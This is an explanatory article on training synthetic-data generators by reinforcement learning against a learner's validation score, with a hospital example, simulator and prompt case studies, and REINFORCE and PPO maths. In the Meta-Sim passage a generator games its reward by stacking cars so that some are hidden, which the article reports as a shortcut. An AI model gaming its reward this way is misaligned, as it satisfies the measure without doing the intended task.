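# Training a synthetic-data generator by reinforcement learning on a downstream model's validation score

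## The generator, the learner and the validation score

Synthetic data are artificial examples that replace or supplement real ones in training a machine-learning model. The generator that produces them may be a graphics simulator that renders street scenes, a statistical model that fills in the rows of a table, or a large language model that writes exam questions. Most developers build a generator to imitate real data and find out afterwards whether its output is useful for training. Reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns to favour those that earn high rewards, can train the generator more directly for usefulness. The generator produces a dataset, a second model (the learner) trains on it, and the learner's score on held-out real data becomes the generator's reward.

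### One turn of the loop

Suppose a hospital wants a classifier to estimate which patients will return as emergencies within thirty days, and it has 600 usable records. That is a typical number for clinical prediction, but rather few for training a model. *An Evaluation of Pretrained Generative Models for Augmenting Small Health Data* (Huet-Dastarac, Dankar et al., 2026) puts the median training set in the field at around 600 records, with some as small as 20. *Augmenting small tabular health data for training prognostic ensemble machine learning models* (Liu, El Kababji et al., 2025) reports that published clinical models have a median of 12.5 recorded events (here, readmissions) for each predictor variable, while stable training often takes more than 200. The hospital therefore uses a generator to create artificial patients, each a row with an age, some diagnoses, some blood values and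 a label for readmission.

The generator produces, say, 2,000 such rows. In the inner loop, a new classifier trains on them. The hospital runs this classifier on real patients whose outcomes it already knows and records the score. It repeats the process with several more batches from the same generator. Some batches yield better classifiers than others, and the outer loop adjusts the generator to make outputs like those in the better batches more probable. Then the cycle starts again. Reinforcement learning treats the generator as a policy, meaning a probability distribution over possible outputs, and the outer loop changes this distribution.

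Before training starts, the hospital has to divide its 600 real records. Suppose 300 go into a training set, which gives the generator its starting point. Another 150 form the validation set, which is used to compute every reward. The last 150 form the test set, which is not used to compute rewards or choose which saved version of the generator to keep.

Validation scores become unreliable faster here than in ordinary machine learning. Huet-Dastarac and colleagues had 10,000 real records for validation and another 10,000 for testing, and used the validation set to decide how many synthetic records to add. A reinforcement-learning loop, by contrast, uses its validation set to compute every reward, and each update moves the generator towards whatever raised the score. With 150 patients and a true accuracy of 80 per cent, the standard error of the measured accuracy is about three percentage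 points. Part of any gain may therefore be due to which 150 patients happened to be in the validation set, and only the test set can reveal this.

Fan, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Teach*, separated the roles further. Their "teacher" was a small network that selected training examples for a student model. They split the training data in half and trained the teacher on the first half, holding out 5 per cent of it to compute rewards. The teacher then chose examples from the second half for a new student, and they measured the reported accuracy on a separate test set. This would hardly be practical for the hospital, because 5 per cent of 300 records is only 15 patients.

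### The objective

Ruiz, Schulter and Chandraker (2018), in *Learning to Simulate*, wrote the whole arrangement as two nested minimisations. In slightly simplified notation:

$$\psi^{*} = \arg\min_{\psi} \sum_{(x,y)\in D_{\text{val}}} L\big(y,\; h(x;\,\theta^{*}(\psi))\big)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \theta^{*}(\psi) = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{(x,y)\in D_{\psi}} L\big(y,\; h(x;\,\theta)\big)$$

$\psi$ (psi) stands for all the generator's adjustable parameters, and $D_{\psi}$ is the synthetic dataset it produces with those parameters. The learner is $h$, with internal weights $\theta$ (theta). Each $x$ is one patient's data, and each $y$ is that patient's outcome. The loss $L$ grows as the learner's prediction gets further from the outcome. "Arg min" means "the value that minimizes what follows", and $D_{\text{val}}$ is the validation set.

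The lower line describes ordinary training, which finds the weights that give the smallest loss on the synthetic patients. The result, $\theta^{*}(\psi)$, depends on $\psi$ because different synthetic patients produce a different classifier. The upper line defines the best generator setting as the one whose classifier has the smallest loss on real validation patients. Because $\psi$ enters the upper line only through $\theta^{*}(\psi)$, the generator can influence its score only through the learner's training. Neither line contains a term that measures how closely the synthetic patients resemble real ones.

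Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, give a more compact version:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{D\sim\pi}\big[\Phi(\mathcal{A}(D))\big]$$

The policy $\pi$ produces a dataset $D$, the training procedure $\mathcal{A}$ turns $D$ into a trained learner, and $\Phi$ scores that learner. The same policy produces a different dataset each time, so the aim has to be a good average score, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes that average.

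### Why backpropagation does not reach the generator

Neural networks normally learn by backpropagation, which works backwards through a calculation to find how much a small change in each weight would change the loss. To train the generator this way, the hospital would need the derivative of the validation loss with respect to $\psi$, but backpropagation cannot pass through several of the steps between $\psi$ and that loss.

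The generator's outputs are random draws. A small change in $\psi$ might raise the probability of a diabetes diagnosis from 0.30 to 0.31, but each artificial patient either has the diagnosis or does not, so the sampled diagnosis has no useful derivative with respect to $\psi$. If the generator is a simulator, its internals may not be differentiable either. Ruiz and colleagues assumed this of their image-rendering engine.

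The gradient must then pass through the learner's whole training run. Standard gradient methods for two-level problems require the lower problem to be smooth and twice differentiable, with an invertible matrix of second derivatives, as Ruiz and colleagues point out. One can instead store every training step and differentiate back through them all, but *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (Sundaram, Quan and colleagues, 2026) describes this as generally intractable when the inner loop has many steps. The hospital's learner is most likely a tree-based model, the most common machine-learning choice in clinical prediction, and its training cannot be differentiated at all because decision trees split patients at hard thresholds.

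Reinforcement learning needs only samples from the generator, a score for each dataset, and a way to make a given output more or less probable. The learner can remain a black box. However, each complete training run produces only one number, which does not show which of the 2,000 artificial patients helped. Thrush and colleagues estimate that this direct approach could take thousands of times as much computation as a typical reinforcement-learning problem for a language model. Their method instead backpropagates through the learner's training to a weight attached to each synthetic example. The resulting derivative, a metagradient, serves as a separate reward for each example. Reinforcement learning still has to update the generator, because the metagradient does not pass through the random draw.

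The same freedom from derivatives led Lewandowski, Muslimani and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Teaching*, to propose reinforcement learning as a general way to improve any learning algorithm. They describe teaching as a Markov decision process, the standard formal model of step-by-step decisions. The state is the learner's current weights, though in practice they use a summary of the learner's inputs and outputs instead. An action changes something about the learner's training, such as its data, objective or step size. The teacher's reward is a one-point penalty for every step until the learner reaches a target performance, plus the latest change in the learner's performance. Their experiments covered the order of practice tasks and the step size of an optimiser. The step-size teacher beat the widely used Adam optimiser at its best fixed setting on two simple image benchmarks, but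 Adam did better on a harder one, CIFAR-10. They did not test data generation, and they caution that the number of possible actions cannot be too large, which would be a problem for a generator that can write any patient record or any sentence.

### Useful data and lifelike data

Researchers judge synthetic data mainly on utility, fidelity and privacy. *A Survey on Deep Learning Approaches for Tabular Data Generation* (Stoian, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz, 2025) defines utility chiefly by whether a model trained on the synthetic table predicts real outcomes about as well as one trained on real data. The usual check is to train a model on synthetic data and test it on real data. The reward in the hospital's loop is the same measurement, made on the validation set instead of the test set.

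Fidelity is how closely the synthetic data match the statistics of the real data. One can compare single columns (such as the spread of haemoglobin values), pairs of columns, or the joint distribution of all of them. Privacy concerns what an outsider could learn about real patients from the synthetic ones. Auditors usually measure it by mounting attacks, such as membership inference, in which the attacker tries to determine whether a given person's record was in the generator's training data. An attack that fails on most patients may still identify a few with confidence, so averages can mislead. *Risk In Context* (2025) treats fidelity, utility and privacy as separate axes. For fidelity it compares column distributions and correlations, and for utility it fits six kinds of classifier to each synthetic table and computes their AUC on held-out data. The AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks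 a random patient who had the event above a random patient who did not, so random guessing gives 0.5.

The argument for rewarding utility directly is that fidelity predicts it poorly, a finding that Stoian and colleagues take from earlier benchmark work. A synthetic table can match the distribution of every column in the hospital's records and still misrepresent the few combinations of values that separate readmitted patients from the rest. A table with far too many rare cases has worse fidelity but may train a better classifier. Ruiz and colleagues make this argument for events with heavy-tailed distributions, such as traffic accidents. Sundaram and colleagues found that synthetic mathematics questions helped a student model even when most of the answers supplied with them were wrong.

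The utility of synthetic data also depends on the model trained on it. When Huet-Dastarac and colleagues added synthetic patients to 50 real ones, the AUC of boosted decision trees rose by 0.076 on average over 13 datasets. For TabPFN, a classifier pretrained on millions of artificial tables, the gain was 0.009 and could have been chance, and repeating real records worked as well as generating new ones. Liu and colleagues, working with boosted trees on seven small clinical datasets, did find generated records better than repeated ones, with an average relative gain in AUC of 15.55 per cent over no augmentation. For a much larger dataset, *High‐Fidelity Synthetic Data Replicates Clinical Prediction Performance in a Million‐Patient Diabetes Cohort* reports no benefit from adding synthetic records to the real ones. The generators in these studies learned to reproduce real data and received no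 reward from a learner, so the results don't show whether reinforcement learning would have done better. They do suggest that if the hospital rewards its generator with a classifier's score, it should use the classifier it intends to deploy.

Resemblance to the real data is still a useful goal, especially when nobody yet knows what the synthetic data will be used for. *Synthetic Tabular Data* (2025) notes that fidelity can be measured with a generic statistical distance, whereas utility has no universal definition because one dataset may serve one task well and another badly. A table tuned for predicting readmission, for example, might be poor for predicting infection. *TabFORGE* (2026) cites a benchmark of 13 generators in which "global utility", a broader measure than the score on a single prediction task, was a better guide to whether the data had kept the dependencies among all their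 columns.

Statistical analysis is the clearest example of a use for which a high validation score is not enough. Economists and census offices need accurate proportions and correlations, which a generator can distort when it is trained only to raise a classifier's score. A doctor who used a hospital's synthetic table to estimate how common kidney disease is among readmitted patients could get a badly wrong answer. Some researchers therefore define utility more broadly, as whether the synthetic data supports the same valid statistical conclusions as the real data, and test this by trying to reproduce published findings.

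A general-purpose table also simplifies the privacy audit, because the hospital can examine one release thoroughly and let many people use it, whereas each task-specific table would need its own audit. The hospital would have to check for leaks whether it aimed for fidelity or a high validation score, since neither measure penalizes copying a real patient's record. In fact, a perfect copy of the records would get a perfect fidelity score. Reinforcement learning can also use rewards other than the learner's validation score. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) describes a generator whose reward came from a discriminator, a model that tries to tell synthetic records from real ones, and leaves rewards for privacy or utility to future work.

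### From selecting data to writing them

The teacher that Fan and colleagues built in 2018 could only keep or discard existing examples. They usually rewarded it for how quickly the student reached a set accuracy on held-out data. In one experiment they rewarded held-out accuracy itself, and a classifier of film reviews reached 89.46 per cent on the test set, against 88.54 per cent without a teacher. In the same year, Ruiz and colleagues created new data by tuning a simulator, and the general framework of Lewandowski and colleagues followed in 2022. Later work used language models as generators. *Montessori-Instruct* (2024) adapted a teacher model to its student, using estimates of how much each synthetic example influenced the student's learning. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues had a model write its own fine-tuning data and rewarded it according to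 how well the updated model performed. Its accuracy on questions about passages it could no longer see rose from 33.5 to 47.0 per cent. Sundaram and colleagues also rewarded measured improvement in January 2026. Much of the work since then has looked for rewards that take less compute than a training run each. Besides the metagradients of Thrush and colleagues, *Optimsyn* (2026) uses an influence-based estimate of each example's training value to reward a model that writes instructions for data generation. *Ask to Distill* (October 2026) scores each candidate question with a frozen student and a frozen teacher, without training a student on it.

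## Choosing what the policy controls

The hospital has to decide which parts of its generator the policy will control. The policy could set a dozen numbers, such as the share of readmissions and the spread of ages, and leave an ordinary sampling program to fill in the rows. Tuning a dozen numbers takes relatively few training runs, but even the best setting may give a poor dataset, because no setting will produce, say, the right link between kidney disease and potassium levels. A policy that fills in every cell itself can produce that link, but it can also produce patients who could not exist, if a classifier trained on them happens to score well. Between these extremes, a policy can write prompts for a frozen generator, or longer instructions for another model.

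### Tuning a traffic simulator

Ruiz and colleagues used a relatively simple set of controls. They modified CARLA, a driving simulator, to build a street block by block and end it at a junction. Up to 21 numbers describe the scenes: the chance that a block contains a car, the mix of five car types, the chance of a house, the length of the road and the mix of four kinds of weather. The simulator uses these numbers to generate random scenes, which it renders with correct labels.

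The policy is a Gaussian distribution over these numbers. Training adjusts its means but keeps its variance at 0.05, so each trial samples values close to the current means. The simulator converts the numbers into probabilities. If four weather types are equally likely, increasing the number for one of them by one standard deviation (about 0.22) raises its probability from 25 to about 29 per cent.

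In each round the policy draws $K$ settings, and the reward for each is the measured validation score of a learner trained on its data. The means then move according to REINFORCE, a rule that Ronald Williams published in 1992:

$$\omega \leftarrow \omega + \eta\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(R(\psi_k)-b\big)\,\frac{\psi_k-\omega}{\sigma^2}$$

$\omega$ stands for the means, $\psi_k$ for the $k$-th setting, $R(\psi_k)$ for its reward, $\sigma^2$ for the variance and $\eta$ for the step size. The baseline $b$ is a moving average of earlier rewards. If the baseline is 0.50 and a dataset with extra rain gets a reward of 0.54, its advantage is 0.04 and the mean for rain goes up, whereas a reward of 0.46 would lower the mean.

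All 21 numbers share that one advantage. If the rainy dataset also had fewer houses, the update credits both changes, and only averaging over many datasets can separate them. A simple calculation shows the cost. Suppose the score depends linearly on $d$ numbers, with slope $g$, and that each measured score carries random error with standard deviation $\tau$ (tau). The averaged gradient becomes as large as its own random error after roughly

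$$K \approx d+1+\frac{d\,\tau^2}{\sigma^2\lVert g\rVert^2}$$

datasets, which the search can spread over several updates. With 21 numbers and perfect measurement, that is 22 training runs. If the measurement error is as large as the differences in score that the policy's own variation produces, it is 43. The number of trials therefore grows in proportion to the number of settings, and faster when the validation score is noisy.

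Ruiz and colleagues could reduce the computation in each trial by training the learner for fewer epochs (passes through its data), generating smaller datasets, or keeping the previous learner's weights instead of starting afresh. A retained learner has trained on more data in total, but some of that data was generated with the poor settings of early rounds.

Their first experiment used points on a plane. Each of two classes formed three clusters, but the simulator could produce only two clusters per class. A support vector machine trained on the tuned data reached an accuracy of 0.996 on the test set, against 0.995 for one trained on data from the true distribution. When the simulator could produce only one cluster per class, accuracy was 0.670. The simulator had to be flexible enough to put the boundary between the classes in the right place, but it did not have to be able to reproduce the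 real data.

The second task was counting cars in rendered images. The validation and test images came from the same simulator at known settings, so Ruiz and colleagues could check the search against those settings. The policy reached the score that they gave, though it took longer from a deliberately bad starting point. Datasets of 20 images were enough to find good settings, and so was a single epoch of training. A learner trained on 20 images will count cars badly, but the search only requires that better settings produce a better score. The final learner then trained on 40,000 images. Ruiz and colleagues warn that a harder task might need fuller training before the rewards become informative.

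They also tested a retained learner, but still computed the rewards in this comparison from fresh ones. The retained learner ended up better than the fresh learners, and it did better when trained on the changing datasets of the whole search than on data from the final settings alone. They attribute the latter result to the greater variety of the data.

The last experiment used real photographs from KITTI, street scenes recorded around Karlsruhe. The learner had to mark the pixels belonging to cars, and the score was intersection over union (IoU), the area where the marked and true car regions overlap, divided by the total area they cover. Training on images simulated with the learned settings gave a test IoU of 0.579, compared with 0.480 for random parameters and 0.407 for random search. The same network reached 0.778 when trained on 982 labelled real images.

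Oddly, random search did worse than random parameters. For the random-parameters baseline, Ruiz and colleagues trained 600 networks, each on data from a different random setting, and kept the one with the highest validation score. Most people would call this random search, and they do not explain how the baseline with that name differed. If the two procedures were essentially the same, chance alone changed the test result by 0.073, most of the 0.099 by which the learned policy beat random parameters.

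Choosing the best of many validation scores makes this worse. Among 600 equally good networks, the highest score will typically lie about three standard deviations above the true level. If the standard deviation is two percentage points, the chosen network looks about six points better than it is, and its test score should be lower by about that much. The learned policy's result also came from the best of 600 validation scores, but a policy that has already moved to a good region draws mostly good candidates, so picking a lucky one does less harm. The improvement may well be real, but its size is uncertain. Ruiz and colleagues repeated the car-counting search with three random seeds, and it converged each time, but for KITTI they give only one figure per method.

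### More settings, and other ways to search them

*AutoSimulate* (Behl, Baydin and colleagues, 2020) compares this method with two standard alternatives, random search and Bayesian optimisation. The original method's code was not public, so the researchers wrote their own version. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to choose which settings to try next. The task was detecting household objects in real images, and the 54 settings were the shares of training images to render at each of 27 places in three scenes, at high or low quality. The paper also proposes a new method, which estimates how the learner's weights would shift after a small change in the simulator and so needs only one training run per update. Scores are mean average precision (mAP), a standard measure of detection accuracy out of 100.

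| Method | Validation mAP | Test mAP | Images generated | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 40.2 | 37.2 | 86,150 | 31.8 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 39.3 | 37.5 | 9,200 | 23.1 |
| Random search | 40.3 | 37.0 | 34,300 | 37.3 |
| AutoSimulate, fastest variant | 40.1 | 37.4 | 2,950 | 0.6 |
| AutoSimulate, most accurate variant | 41.4 | 45.9 | 17,850 | 8.5 |

REINFORCE, Bayesian optimisation and random search are practically tied in accuracy, although Behl and colleagues conclude that the other two outperform REINFORCE. Bayesian optimisation needed clearly fewer resources than REINFORCE, while random search needed fewer images but more time. With a smaller learner of 22 layers instead of 112, REINFORCE was the most accurate, at 24.7 mAP against 20.6 for random search and 19.5 for Bayesian optimisation. The variant in the last row of the table led REINFORCE by 1.2 points on the validation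 set and by 8.7 on the test set, so the validation set was a poor guide to how much better one setting was than another.

In *Task2Sim*, Mishra, Panda and colleagues (2021) gave their policy much less to control. It sets eight switches, each of which determines whether the simulator varies one property, such as the background or the direction of the light. The best settings depend on the task. In a preliminary test, random surface materials raised accuracy on photographs of house numbers from 35.6 to 44.8 per cent but lowered it on satellite images from 90.2 to 84.5. The policy therefore takes a numerical description of the task as input. To compute each reward, they pre-trained an image network on synthetic pictures and measured how well a nearest-neighbour classifier performed on the network's features. They used this as a proxy for their actual target, accuracy after fine-tuning, because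 it takes less computation.

The policy also worked on eight tasks it had not been trained on. After fine-tuning, networks pre-trained on its data averaged 88.8 per cent, against 83.5 for random switch settings and 78.2 with every switch on. On the training tasks, its advantage over switching everything on disappeared once there were a million synthetic images, so someone who can render that many may not need a policy. It is also not obvious that eight switches require reinforcement learning, since one could pre-train a network on each of their 256 combinations. Mishra and colleagues rule out brute force because the number of combinations grows too quickly as settings are added, which is true of larger simulators but not of the one they tested.

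Controlling individual objects is a much larger step. In *Meta-Sim* (Kar, Prakash and colleagues, 2019), hand-written rules, called a scene grammar, decide which objects appear in a street, and a neural network then adjusts the position and direction of each car, house and tree. Kar and colleagues first trained this network to make the rendered images statistically similar to unlabelled photographs from KITTI. They then trained it with REINFORCE, using a car detector's score on 100 labelled photographs as the reward. On the easiest test cases, average precision rose from 63.7 with the original grammar to 65.9 after the matching phase and 66.7 after the reward phase. The reward phase added nothing on moderate cases and 0.2 points on hard ones. It had only eight policy updates, one per epoch, which is very few for a policy that places every object in every scene.

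The 100 labelled photographs were more valuable as training data than as validation data. When Kar and colleagues fine-tuned the detector on them, its score on easy cases reached 71.3 with the untuned grammar. Tuning the generator as well raised the score to 72.4. The hospital faces the same trade-off, since the classifier cannot learn from patients in the validation set.

*Meta-Sim* also shows that a generator with more freedom can find shortcuts. The network could move cars but not remove them. In some crowded scenes it placed two cars in the same spot, so that only one was visible. Kar and colleagues write that it "learns to cheat its way to good data". A simulator that sets only the overall density of traffic cannot overlap cars to hide them.

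*Meta-Sim2* (Devaranjan, Kar and Fidler, 2020) lets the policy choose the grammar's rules too, including how many cars a scene contains. Because these choices are discrete, it uses reinforcement learning. The reward is the similarity between the features of synthetic and real images, not a learner's score, but a detector trained on the resulting data still improved. *Steerable Scene Generation with Post Training and Inference-Time Search* (Pfaff, Dai and colleagues, 2025) generates scenes without a grammar, using a diffusion model trained on scenes from hand-written procedures. The model chooses objects from a fixed library and places them in three dimensions. Reinforcement learning can then steer it towards goals that the original scenes did not meet.

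The strongest recent result from tuning a simulator used no reinforcement learning. In *Active Generative Simulation*, Ma, Saxena and colleagues (2026) tuned a simulator to produce demonstrations for a robot arm that had only ten real ones per task. The simulator had eight continuous settings (the camera's angle, the table's colour and the positions of objects) and a choice of task. They generated 800 demonstrations at random settings and used metagradients to train a network that rates each one by how much it helps a robot controller predict held-out real demonstrations. Then they generated new data around the highly rated settings. Controllers trained on this new data completed 58 of 80 real trials, compared with 57 when an expert had aligned the simulator by hand, 26 with real demonstrations alone, and 23 with simulated data from random settings.

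The method replaces hundreds of complete training runs with one rating stage, but it relies on having few settings. Ma and colleagues warn that 800 random samples can miss a small region of useful settings, and that their estimate of where the good data lie becomes less reliable as settings are added. Searching the settings cannot correct errors in anything they don't control, such as the lighting in the room.

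### Prompts to a frozen generator

A policy that controls the prompt has access to everything a large pretrained model can draw or write, but chooses only a few words. In *Reinforcement Learning with Generative Models for Compact Support Sets*, Schiavone and Li (2024) used the image generator Stable Diffusion without changing its weights. Their policy filled in the template "A {domain} of a {class}, {class}, and {class}". The domain is one of five words, such as "photograph" or "painting", and the classes come from the dataset. Naming the same class three times gives a typical example of it, while naming different classes gives a mixture, usually dominated by the first. Schiavone and Li wanted these mixtures because they lie near the boundaries between classes.

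At each step, the policy picks a prompt and Stable Diffusion adds ten images to the real training data. A classifier trains on the combined set, and the policy receives

$$r = \Delta\text{accuracy} - \Delta\text{entropy},$$

where $\Delta$ (delta) means the change since the previous step, measured on the validation set. Entropy is high when the classifier spreads its probability over many classes and low when it is confident. The policy updates by PPO, a relative of REINFORCE that limits how far one update can go. An episode ends at 400 synthetic images.

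Schiavone and Li tested five network architectures on two sets of small photographs, CIFAR-10 with 10 classes and Tiny ImageNet with 200. EfficientNetV2 did best on CIFAR-10, with a test accuracy of 94.1 per cent without synthetic images, 94.3 with 400 from random prompts and 95.2 with 400 from the learned policy. Across the five networks, the policy beat random prompts by 0.3 to 0.9 points on CIFAR-10 and by 0.2 to 0.5 on Tiny ImageNet. The test sets held 6,000 and 10,000 images, so the standard errors of the accuracies are about 0.3 and 0.5 points respectively. Schiavone and Li report neither error bars nor repeated runs. The policy did better in all ten comparisons, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole effect, but the individual gains are too small to rank the networks.

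The sentence template keeps the search manageable on CIFAR-10, where it allows 5,000 prompts, but it allows 40 million on Tiny ImageNet, where the gains were smaller. Much of the reward at each step is also probably noise, because adding ten new images to 48,000 real ones can hardly change a classifier's accuracy more than retraining it with a different random seed would.

Freezing the generator limits what can go wrong with the images, since Stable Diffusion keeps producing recognisable pictures whatever the policy chooses. The policy can still use the template to produce a picture that blends a cat, a truck and a frog. Such a picture has no single correct label, and Schiavone and Li do not specify how they labelled these mixtures. The entropy term also rewards the policy for making the classifier more confident, whether or not its predictions are correct.

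Later work on prompts has moved away from using the learner's score as a reward. *Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) has one language model generate a batch of texts and a second one criticise it, and revises the prompt over a fixed number of rounds. It selects the prompt with the most diverse output, and trains no learner until the search is over. Each trial therefore takes little compute, but the method assumes that diverse data are useful.

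A policy that controls only the words of a prompt also cannot change some of the settings that matter. *Fast and Useful* (2026) studied image generators that have been compressed to work in a few steps, which tends to make their pictures less varied. It measured how classifiers' accuracy on real images depends on guidance (how strictly a picture follows its prompt) and on the generator's first steps, then used the results to build small add-on weights for two such generators. With simple template prompts, classifiers trained on synthetic versions of ImageNet scored 3.5 and 5.4 points higher with these weights than with earlier fixed corrections.

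### Instructions, rows and whole texts

Instructions like those in *Optimsyn* give a second model a procedure to follow, not just a subject. One good instruction can improve thousands of examples, so the policy has far less to learn than if it wrote every example itself. But the second model may misinterpret an instruction or fail to carry it out, and the reward then reflects that model's mistakes as well as the policy's choices.

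Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DriveDreamer-RSI*, ran into this problem with a language-model agent that edits driving scenes. The agent sees where a detector performs badly and requests changes such as "insert a motorcycle on the left" or "make it rain". Other models make the changes and turn the scene into labelled video. When the agent planned all its edits at once, without checking the results, the system accepted 117 of 1,248 insertions even though the picture had not changed, leaving labels for objects that were not there. Letting the agent check each result and retry reduced such errors.

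After each round of detector training, a language model turns the results into written advice for the next round, so no policy gradient is involved. Three rounds raised mAP to 46.0, compared with 39.8 for real data alone and 41.9 for regenerating the whole training set. From the first round to the third, the score rose by 1.8 points with the written advice and 0.9 without it. A general language model already contains a good deal of knowledge about traffic, which may explain why so few trials are enough. The scores are probably too favourable, because in each round Yao and colleagues chose the 75 worst of 150 validation scenes as targets for new data, and they measured the final result on the same 150 scenes.

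The policy has the most freedom when it writes the data directly. Some table generators fill in each patient's row one cell at a time. With 20 columns and 2,000 patients, the hospital's policy would make 40,000 choices for each validation score. Free text is harder still, because the policy chooses each word from tens of thousands. Training at this level is feasible only because the policy starts from a model that already writes sensible text and researchers have found ways to reward examples individually.

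Thrush and colleagues do both. Their generator is a language model, and because each text has its own metagradient, they can pool all the texts from one round into a single training set and train the learner only once. In *Ask to Distill*, the policy that writes questions starts as a copy of the student model, and each question receives one reward when it is complete. The score takes little compute because it requires no reference answer, but this also means the reward does not depend on whether a question has a correct answer.

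The hospital can train its downstream model faster than most of these projects can, because a tree-based classifier for a few hundred patients may take about a second. Ten thousand inner loops would then take less than three hours, so the hospital could train a policy that writes whole rows. But all ten thousand scores would come from the same 150 validation patients, and the more freely the policy can shape each row, the more it can overfit to them. A policy that controls only a dozen settings has much less room to overfit, and a doctor can check whether each setting makes medical sense.

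## Updating the generator with PPO and related methods

Once the hospital has validation scores for several datasets, it uses them to update the generator's weights. The simplest way is REINFORCE, the rule that Ruiz and colleagues used to tune 21 parameters of a driving simulator. The same rule can adjust the millions of weights in a model that generates whole patient records. PPO allows several updates from one batch of scores. Two later methods, GRPO and RLOO, compare each dataset's score with the scores of the others in its batch.

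### The policy gradient

Let $\pi_\psi(D)$ be the probability that a generator with weights $\psi$ produces the dataset $D$, and $R(D)$ the validation score of a learner trained on $D$. The hospital wants to raise the average score, which is a sum over all possible datasets:

$$J(\psi)=\sum_D \pi_\psi(D)\,R(D)$$

Changing $\psi$ changes how probable each dataset is, but not the score that a given dataset earns. The derivative therefore acts only on the probabilities ($\nabla$ means the derivative with respect to every weight in $\psi$):

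$$\nabla J=\sum_D R(D)\,\nabla\pi_\psi(D)$$

Nobody can list every possible dataset, so this sum has to become an average that the hospital can estimate from samples. The derivative of a logarithm is $\nabla\log\pi=\nabla\pi/\pi$, which means that $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$. Substituting this gives

$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}_{D\sim\pi_\psi}\big[R(D)\,\nabla\log\pi_\psi(D)\big]\;\approx\;\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}R(D_k)\,\nabla\log\pi_\psi(D_k).$$

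The right-hand side is the REINFORCE estimate from $K$ sampled datasets. Each $\nabla\log\pi_\psi(D_k)$ is the direction to move the weights to make $D_k$ more probable, and the score $R(D_k)$ determines how far to move them. The estimate depends on the learner only through this score, so the learner's training does not have to be differentiable.

Raw scores give a very noisy estimate of the gradient. Suppose the generator makes a single choice, whether to include a diabetes diagnosis, and includes it with probability 0.30. The score is 0.81 with the diagnosis and 0.80 without it. If the adjustable weight is the log-odds of the diagnosis, $\nabla\log\pi$ is 0.70 when the generator includes it and −0.30 when it does not. One sample gives a gradient estimate of either 0.81 × 0.70 = 0.567 or 0.80 × −0.30 = −0.240. The expected value of the estimate is the true gradient, 0.0021, but its standard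 deviation is 0.37. The hospital would need about 31,000 samples to reduce the standard error to the size of the gradient.

Subtracting a baseline, here the average score of 0.803, changes the two possible results to 0.007 × 0.70 = 0.0049 and −0.003 × −0.30 = 0.0009. They still average 0.0021, but the standard deviation is now 0.0018, about 200 times smaller. The average stays the same because probabilities always sum to one. For any fixed baseline $b$,

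$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\,\nabla\log\pi_\psi(D)\big]=b\sum_D\nabla\pi_\psi(D)=b\,\nabla 1=0.$$

This proof requires a baseline that does not depend on the dataset being scored. A baseline removes only what the scores have in common, so it does not remove the noise from retraining the classifier, which might score 0.80 on one run and 0.82 on the next with the same dataset.

### PPO and the clipped objective

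The REINFORCE estimate is correct only for the generator that produced the datasets. After one step the weights have changed, and strictly speaking the hospital should discard its $K$ training runs and start again. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, takes several steps on the same batch. It weights each output $o$ by how much more or less probable the output has become,

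$$\rho=\frac{\pi_\psi(o)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o)},$$

and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(\rho\hat A,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A\big)\big].$$

$\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the generator that produced the batch, $\hat A$ is the advantage, and "clip" replaces a ratio outside the allowed range with the nearest limit. With $\epsilon=0.2$, the range is 0.8 to 1.2.

| Ratio $\rho$ | Advantage $\hat A$ | $\rho\hat A$ | With clipped ratio | Smaller of the two | Effect on the next step |
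|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | +2 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 | none |
| 0.7 | −2 | −1.4 | −1.6 | −1.6 | none |
| 1.3 | −2 | −2.6 | −2.4 | −2.6 | makes the output less probable |
| 0.7 | +2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.4 | makes the output more probable |

In the first row, a good output is already 30 per cent more probable than when the batch began. The objective stays at 2.4 however much further the ratio rises, so this output has no further effect on the update. The same is true in the second row, where a bad output has already become much less probable. In the third row, a bad output has become more probable, perhaps because an earlier step favoured a similar patient. The objective keeps the unclipped value of −2.6, so the gradient still pushes the probability down. Clipping thus stops updates from going too far in the right direction without blocking the correction of mistakes.

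Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven simulated robots and scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Taking several steps without clipping averaged −0.39, while clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82. Those policies started from random weights, whereas *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) studied pretrained language models. It found that clipping took effect less than 5 per cent of the time and that turning it off made little difference. When a model of human preferences provided the rewards, plain REINFORCE had a win rate 3.2 to 20.3 per cent higher than PPO's.

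If the generator takes only one step per batch, every probability ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. The hospital's classifier trains in about a second, so the hospital can easily generate and score new datasets for every step. A laboratory whose learner takes hours to train has more reason to reuse each batch for several steps, which makes clipping more useful.

Clipping also usually applies to individual tokens or table cells, so it can allow a large change in the probability of a whole dataset. The hospital's 2,000 patients have 40,000 cells. If an update made every cell in one dataset 0.1 per cent more probable, each cell's ratio would be 1.001, well inside the range, but the dataset would become more than $10^{17}$ times as probable. Another limit is needed to keep the generator as a whole from drifting.

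### The penalty for leaving the reference model

The usual limit is a penalty for moving away from a frozen reference model, normally the generator as it was before reinforcement learning. Ahmadian and colleagues write the adjusted reward as

$$R'(o)=R(o)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\psi(o)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o)}.$$

The penalty is $2.3\beta$ for an output that the generator now produces ten times as often as the reference does. The average of the log probability ratio over the generator's outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

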